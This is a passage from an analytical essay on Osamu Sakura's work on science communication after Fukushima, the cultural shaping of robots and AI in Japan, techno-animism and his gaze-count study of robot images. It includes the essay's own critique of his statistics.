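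He instead proposed a "double interpreter model", in which intermediaries would help local people and experts understand each other. The name suggests two interpreters, perhaps one closer to each side. He also repeated his call for a war on two fronts, warning that "the enemy of our enemy is not always our friends". For example, someone who opposes an arrogant expert may still be wrong about radiation.

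This account of what careless criticism can do is persuasive, but it depends on knowing which experts deserve trust. Sakura wrote of bringing "reliable experts" together with local people. In the weeks after an accident, people disagree about which experts are reliable. If Shimazono was right that experts were underestimating the danger, a crisis was the worst time to hold back criticism. It is also unclear when the crisis ended and ordinary criticism could resume.

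Other scholars saw the field differently. Masaharu Kitamura, a nuclear researcher, put his own questions to STS scholars in the same volume as Sakura's paper. He had concluded from public dialogues held before the accident that the field needed an efficient way to get from mutual trust to social consensus. Togo Tsukahara (2018), in *Japanese STS and Science Criticism*, made nearly the opposite complaint to Sakura's. He thought that mainstream Japanese STS had given up criticism for mediation and become too ready to compromise with political and economic interests. Sakura and Tsukahara could both be partly right, because Sakura was writing about how some researchers behaved after one accident and Tsukahara about the direction of a whole field. But they disagree on the remedy, since the interpreters Sakura wanted are mediators.

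### Convenience and happiness

Between 2011 and 2013 Sakura also wrote an eight-part series, "Does 'convenience' make human beings unhappy?", for the magazine *Kangaeru Hito*. Two instalments were about the disaster. Others dealt with tools and with whether convenience destroys communities, and the last was about giving minority opinions a permanent place. His 2013 book has almost the same title, but as a statement, 「便利」は人を不幸にする ("Convenience makes people unhappy").

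He gave one reason for this unease in a 2012 essay on living with science and technology. People mostly think about today and the next few weeks, and can hardly imagine the world 50 or 100 years ahead. Science goes far beyond these limits, and it conflicts with intuition when it shows that heavy and light objects fall at the same speed, that the Earth goes round the Sun and that humans evolved from other animals. Sakura fully accepted evolution, but noted that many people still struggle to accept that God played no part in human origins. So science can open up new worlds and still make people unhappy. Evolution is a rather different case from a convenient appliance, though, because it may upset people's beliefs, whereas an appliance changes how they live.

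His main book of these years, 科学とはなにか ("What Is Science?"), came out in 2020, with a subtitle describing it as a new theory of science. He was asking at the time who science belongs to, and he gave a lecture on that question the same year. In 2021 he published an article on what should count as a research achievement.

In his 2021 interview with JST, he described ordinary citizens as the core users of science and technology. He thought they should start from their own lives and values and ask what knowledge would be useful, without feeling that they must first master the technology. He also wanted scientists to think harder about what they could say about happiness. In his view, they had largely left the subject to philosophy and religion since the mid-twentieth century, after states had used science for their own ends with terrible consequences.

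His example was a care worker who had trained as a physical therapist. Care homes have routines that staff learn by experience, such as taking residents to the toilet after breakfast. By studying physiology, the care worker learned that these routines rested on general principles of how the body works. Nobody had connected the two before, because physiologists knew nothing about care homes and the staff knew nothing about physiology. The care worker had managed it by learning both, but Sakura wanted a regular process for translating specialist knowledge into everyday knowledge.

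He saw a model in *tojisha-kenkyu*, in which people research their own condition. By his account, it began when a man with a mental illness, whose treatments had not worked, started to investigate his difficulties by talking with a social worker. Participants draw on scientific knowledge but describe their experience in their own words, which helps to connect a diagnosis with what it feels like to live with it. Shinichiro Kumagaya, a paediatrician who has cerebral palsy, now heads a laboratory for this research at the University of Tokyo. The method suits conditions that people can observe in themselves. It would have been less help to the residents of Fukushima, who could not feel the radiation they were worried about and needed someone they trusted to measure it.

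## What has he argued about robots, AI and society?

Sakura's central claim about AI and robots is that people change a technology as it spreads, so its makers do not alone decide what it becomes. People's culture and history affect how they change it. He worked on this from 2017 at RIKEN's Center for Advanced Intelligence Project (AIP), alongside his Tokyo post. His main attempt to show the influence of culture compares pictures of robots on the web with old Japanese prints of mothers and children.

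### The RIKEN team

His Science, Technology and Society Team has since closed. The team's web page, RIKEN AIP's *Osamu Sakura*, is labelled "closed", and the brochure RIKEN AIP (2026) issued in April, after reorganising the centre, does not list the team. The team was still presenting results in March, so it probably closed at the end of that month, when the Japanese financial year ends.

The team was small. Its deputy director, Shin-ichi Fukuzumi, studies how people use software and other systems. The visiting scientists included Yueh-Hsuan Weng, who has worked on privacy between people and robots, and Nozomi Ohtsuki, who wrote the report on Sakura's retirement event. Sakura's own work on the team dealt with the public image of AI and robots in Japan and its neighbours, including in science fiction.

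Fukuzumi's side dealt with "quality in use", meaning how good a system is when people use it. Engineers had mostly equated this with usability for the person operating the system. Sakura's 2022 poster, *Science, Technology and Society Team*, outlines the team's model, which also covers customers, operators and the general public. The model includes social acceptability among the qualities developers should assess. RIKEN AIP lists a 2022 article in which Fukuzumi and two colleagues applied the model to a driverless bus. Passengers might be happy with such a bus while cyclists on the same road were afraid of it, and a measure based only on passengers would not capture the cyclists' fear.

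The model became an international standard. In the team's last poster, *Science, Technology and Society Team*, Sakura (2026) reported that the model could express quality in use as a function of the effects on different groups, not only as value for money. Treating acceptability as a quality lets engineers consider it while they can still change the design, much as his consultation service did for researchers working on brain-machine interfaces. But the result depends on whom the developers count as the public, and people can only judge uses that somebody has thought of.

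### Why a list of issues is not enough

Sakura wrote about that last difficulty in articles on self-driving cars. NII lists one from 2020, 自動運転を社会の側から考える ("Thinking about automated driving from society's side"). When a new technology appears, researchers and officials often list the ethical, legal and social issues it raises. For a self-driving car, these might include who pays after a crash and who may look at the camera footage.

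In *Robot and ukiyo-e*, Sakura (2021) objected that such a list is not sufficient, because a technology in use acquires functions that its developers did not anticipate. Society responds to these functions, and its responses change the technology. Scholars call this mutual influence the social shaping of technology. Suppose self-driving cars reached a mountain village that had lost its bus service. The residents might mostly send them out empty to fetch medicine and shopping. The makers might then design a car with no seats, which would raise issues that nobody assessing the original car would have listed.

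Researchers could update the lists of issues or add culture to them, but such lists mainly cover what a technology may do to society. Sakura wanted them to study what society does to the technology as well. That requires a way to find out how a culture affects people's view of a machine, and *Robot and ukiyo-e* was his attempt at one.

### Counting gazes

Historians have long used paintings to work out how people in the past saw one another. Sakura assumed that photographers and illustrators likewise reveal, without meaning to, how they see robots. He searched Google for images using the keywords "robot, human, relationships" in February 2021 and "robots, people, interpersonal" in June, along with their Japanese equivalents. The journal had received his paper in April, so he may have added the second search at a reviewer's request.

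From each search, he took the first 100 pictures that showed a person or a robot. If a picture showed both, he noted whether they faced each other or looked in the same direction.

| Search | Facing each other | Looking the same way | Share facing each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, English | 39 | 12 | 76% |
| First, Japanese | 12 | 21 | 36% |
| Second, English | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Second, Japanese | 11 | 16 | 41% |

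The first Japanese search also returned 50 pictures of robots with no person in them, compared with 15 in English. Sakura took this as a sign that people in Japan see robots as somewhat independent beings that they can discuss without referring to humans.

### From mothers and children to robots

He drew on developmental psychology to interpret the gazes. Newborn babies cannot follow their mother's gaze to an object. At around nine months they begin to share attention with her, so both can look at a third thing and know that it concerns them both. Sakura argued that a picture of a person and a robot looking the same way presents the robot as capable of sharing attention, whereas a picture of the two facing each other shows a closed pair.

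The psychiatrist Osamu Kitayama had studied 213 images of mothers and children in ukiyo-e, the popular prints and paintings of Japan's Edo period (1603–1868). In about 20% of them, or about half on a looser definition, the two were looking at the same thing, often something fleeting such as falling petals or a hazy moon. The figure for Western paintings was about 5%. Kitayama called this shared attention "viewing together" and took it as a pattern of Japanese relationships, between adults as well as between mother and child.

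Sakura connected it with *seken*, a word that the historian Kinya Abe used for the loosely defined circle of people whose opinions constrain what a Japanese person does. He concluded that Japanese pictures reflect an unconscious view of robots as fellow members of the *seken*. He thought the face-to-face pictures might show a robot as a subordinate, rather like a pet.

He found further support in art history, where several scholars have argued that the frame of a Japanese painting is not a firm border. Hiroshige's print of a ferry at Haneda shows only the boatman's hands and part of his feet, as if the rest of him were outside the picture with the viewer. If people look at photographs in the same way, a robot in a Japanese photograph shares a world with the viewer as well as with the person beside it.

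Sakura saw the same contrast in photographs of primatologists. Japanese researchers often appeared beside gorillas and chimpanzees, looking in the same direction as the animals, while Europeans and Americans more often faced them. Robots and apes are both "human-like but non-human", so he thought a culture might treat them alike. He linked this to the Kyoto school's readiness to describe monkeys in human terms. His data on the photographs were preliminary, and he had not published them.

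### Do the counts support the argument?

Sakura used chi-squared tests, which measure how far counts differ from what one would expect if language made no difference. He reported values of 16.7 for the first search and 16.8 for the second, but his counts give about 13.5 and 8.1. Assuming that each kind of picture should split evenly between the two languages produces his first figure, but the English search had 51 usable pictures and the Japanese only 33. The second figure looks like a slip, because the probability printed beside it (below 0.005) fits 8.1.

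Neither mistake overturns the result. Chance alone would produce differences this large about twice in 10,000 tries for the first search and four times in 1,000 for the second. These odds assume the pictures are independent, but one stock photograph can appear on dozens of websites. When Sakura compared all the types of picture in the second search, including those with only a person or only a robot, the difference between the languages was no longer statistically significant.

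The way he sorted the pictures is a bigger worry. He wrote that there was no ambiguity in the classification, but in the first search he set aside 24 English pictures and 8 Japanese ones because he could not tell where the person and the robot were looking. If all 24 English pictures showed a shared gaze and all 8 Japanese ones showed the pair facing each other, the share facing each other would be 52% in the English pictures and 49% in the Japanese ones, and the difference would almost disappear. That is an unlikely extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on one person's judgement. Sakura reported no second coder, and he already had the idea of "viewing together" in mind when he sorted the pictures. A 2019 conference abstract, *A preliminary discussion on cultural variabilities in human-AI relation*, had applied it to robots.

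He also counted pictures in which the person and the robot both looked at the viewer as "looking the same way". This fits his argument about the frame, but such pictures are quite unlike one of a mother and child watching petals fall. An engineer posing with a new robot for the press will normally face the camera in any country.

Sakura considered whether Google's algorithms might have produced the difference, but saw no reason why they should link composition with language. He added that any bias would probably come from data that reflect real society. But the keywords could have affected the results even if the algorithm was unbiased. In English, "relationships" often suggests couples, who are often photographed gazing at each other, while the Japanese word 関係 covers connections of almost any kind. Sakura had a similar problem when he tried the method on apes and the word "relation" brought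 up diagrams of evolutionary descent.

Even if the counts are right, a shared gaze is weak evidence of fellowship. Four in five of Kitayama's prints did not show viewing together on the strict definition. The comparison with mothers and children also fits awkwardly with the idea of robots as near-equals, and on the 2022 poster Sakura described robots as akin to small children. His comparisons with pets were inconsistent too. He compared the Western robot to a pet to suggest that it was subordinate, but he thought two Japanese pictures of robots with pets and no people might show how close robots are to companion animals in Japan.

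He called the analysis preliminary and said it needed help from experts on Japanese painting, a closer examination of animism, comparisons within East Asia, and more attention to Western thinkers, such as Henri Bergson, who do not separate people sharply from their surroundings. These are sensible suggestions, but none concerns the counting. It would be easier to start by using independent coders and searching with several different keywords.

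### Are the Japanese fonder of robots?

In the paper, Sakura tried to explain why Japan accepts robots so readily, but it is doubtful that Japan does so in the sense he needed. He pointed out that Japan had more industrial robots than any other country until China overtook it in 2015. But a car factory buys a welding robot because it welds well, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a comrade. He also acknowledged that most surveys had found no significant difference between cultures in how much people liked robots, and that a few had found slightly more dislike in Japan than in the West.

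He could reply that people do not have to like their fellows. The surveys would then fit his reading of the pictures, but the pictures would no longer explain why Japan accepts robots.

Another popular explanation is techno-animism, the supposed Japanese tendency to treat technological objects as if they had life or spirit. The American anthropologist Anne Allison made the term famous in 2006. Sakura led a project on it from April 2019 to March 2023, with Akinori Kubo of Hitotsubashi University and Tatsuhiro Kamisato of Chiba University. At the project's closing symposium in December 2022, the philosopher Makoto Kureha argued that the idea was doubtful and possibly dangerous.

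In his talk *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), Kureha (2022) traced the term to the Japanese anthropologist Takuji Okuno in 1983. He accepted that Japanese people are more likely than others to say that objects can have souls, but he found no evidence that they are friendlier to robots. In one comparison of seven countries, Americans were the most positive about robots. He also rejected the idea that the attitude comes from an old harmony with nature, since people in Japan cleared forests heavily for centuries. He thought it unwise to celebrate the attitude, because a manufacturer could exploit it by telling owners that their robot "needs" something they would not otherwise buy.

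Sakura's project eventually raised some of the same doubts. According to KAKEN, preliminary fieldwork in South Korea and Taiwan suggested that memorial rites for dolls and animals, which people had thought peculiar to Japan, have parallels there. But the sense of unity with nature, which *Robot and ukiyo-e* had treated as common to East Asia, seemed to differ somewhat between these societies. In his final report, *AIとロボットの社会受容におけるテクノアニミズム概念の有効性の検討と国際比較* (2023), Sakura wrote that some Japanese robotics does have techno-animist elements, but that more research was needed to tell whether techno-animism is uniquely Japanese.

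Other scholars object to the contrast between East and West itself. White and Katsuno (2022), in *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, note that Japanese roboticists and foreign academics have both promoted the image of Japan as having a special affinity for robots. Yet the designers of several Japanese companion robots, including Sony's robot dog AIBO, drew on the American psychologist Paul Ekman's theory of universal emotions. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, likewise questions the ideology behind the claim that ancient animism makes Japanese people accept robots.

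Since then, Sakura has worked more on the history of the idea. In a 2025 chapter, he and M. Yuki traced the roots of techno-animism in Japan. *社会における人工知能研究グループ研究成果* (2026), RIKEN's summary of the team's results for a government committee, presents Tadao Umesao as the originator of techno-animist theory and Shinobu Orikuchi as the central figure in Japanese animist thought. Umesao was also the subject of Sakura's 2011 essay on the earthquake. This research is safer because it can show what Japanese thinkers believed about objects without assuming that the public feels the same way.

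### Fear of AI

In *Robot and ukiyo-e*, Sakura also suggested that predictions of AI dominating humanity or wiping it out had resonated less in Japan than in the West, and that the Japanese view of robots might be part of the reason. He allowed that the causation could be reversed, with Western fear of robots producing the face-to-face pictures. But he cited no survey of how common these fears were in either place. Surveys about liking robots cannot answer that question, since someone may be fond of a robot dog and still worry about what a much more capable system could do.

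Some evidence from outside Japan indicates that culture affects what people want from AI. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked European American, African American and Chinese respondents to imagine their ideal AI. Compared with the European Americans, the Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it. This is broadly the contrast Sakura had in mind, though the study had no Japanese group and dealt with hopes more than fears. African Americans' answers resembled those of both other groups, which is hard to fit into a simple division between East and West.

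Sakura has also suggested that techno-animism could help to ease unnecessary anxiety about AI and excessive rejection of it. He proposed this as a hypothesis in *AI と安心感* ("AI and the Sense of Security"), an abstract for a Science Council of Japan forum (Sakura, 2022). He noted that people use the term "AI" very loosely, and that few specialists even call themselves AI experts. Software has no colour, shape or smell, so people can picture it only by attaching it to something concrete.

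It is hard to judge which fears are "unnecessary", as it was with fear of radiation after Fukushima. Techno-animism cannot show how dangerous a system is, and a friendly image might calm people who have good reason to worry.

### Generative AI

When generative AI became widely available, Sakura wrote about it for the national press. In 2023 he wrote about its impact on education in the business newspaper *Nikkei*, under a headline about the need to see through the 適当さ (*tekitōsa*) of its answers. The word is well chosen, because *tekitō* can mean either "suitable" or "slapdash", and a chatbot's answer may look suitable when it is slapdash. Another article that year, in the *Asahi* newspaper, had a headline describing AI as existing alongside humans.

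He returned to education in August 2025 with a talk in Kyoto called "Not education through technology, but technology for education". The title fits his 2021 JST interview, in which he put people's own lives before the technology.
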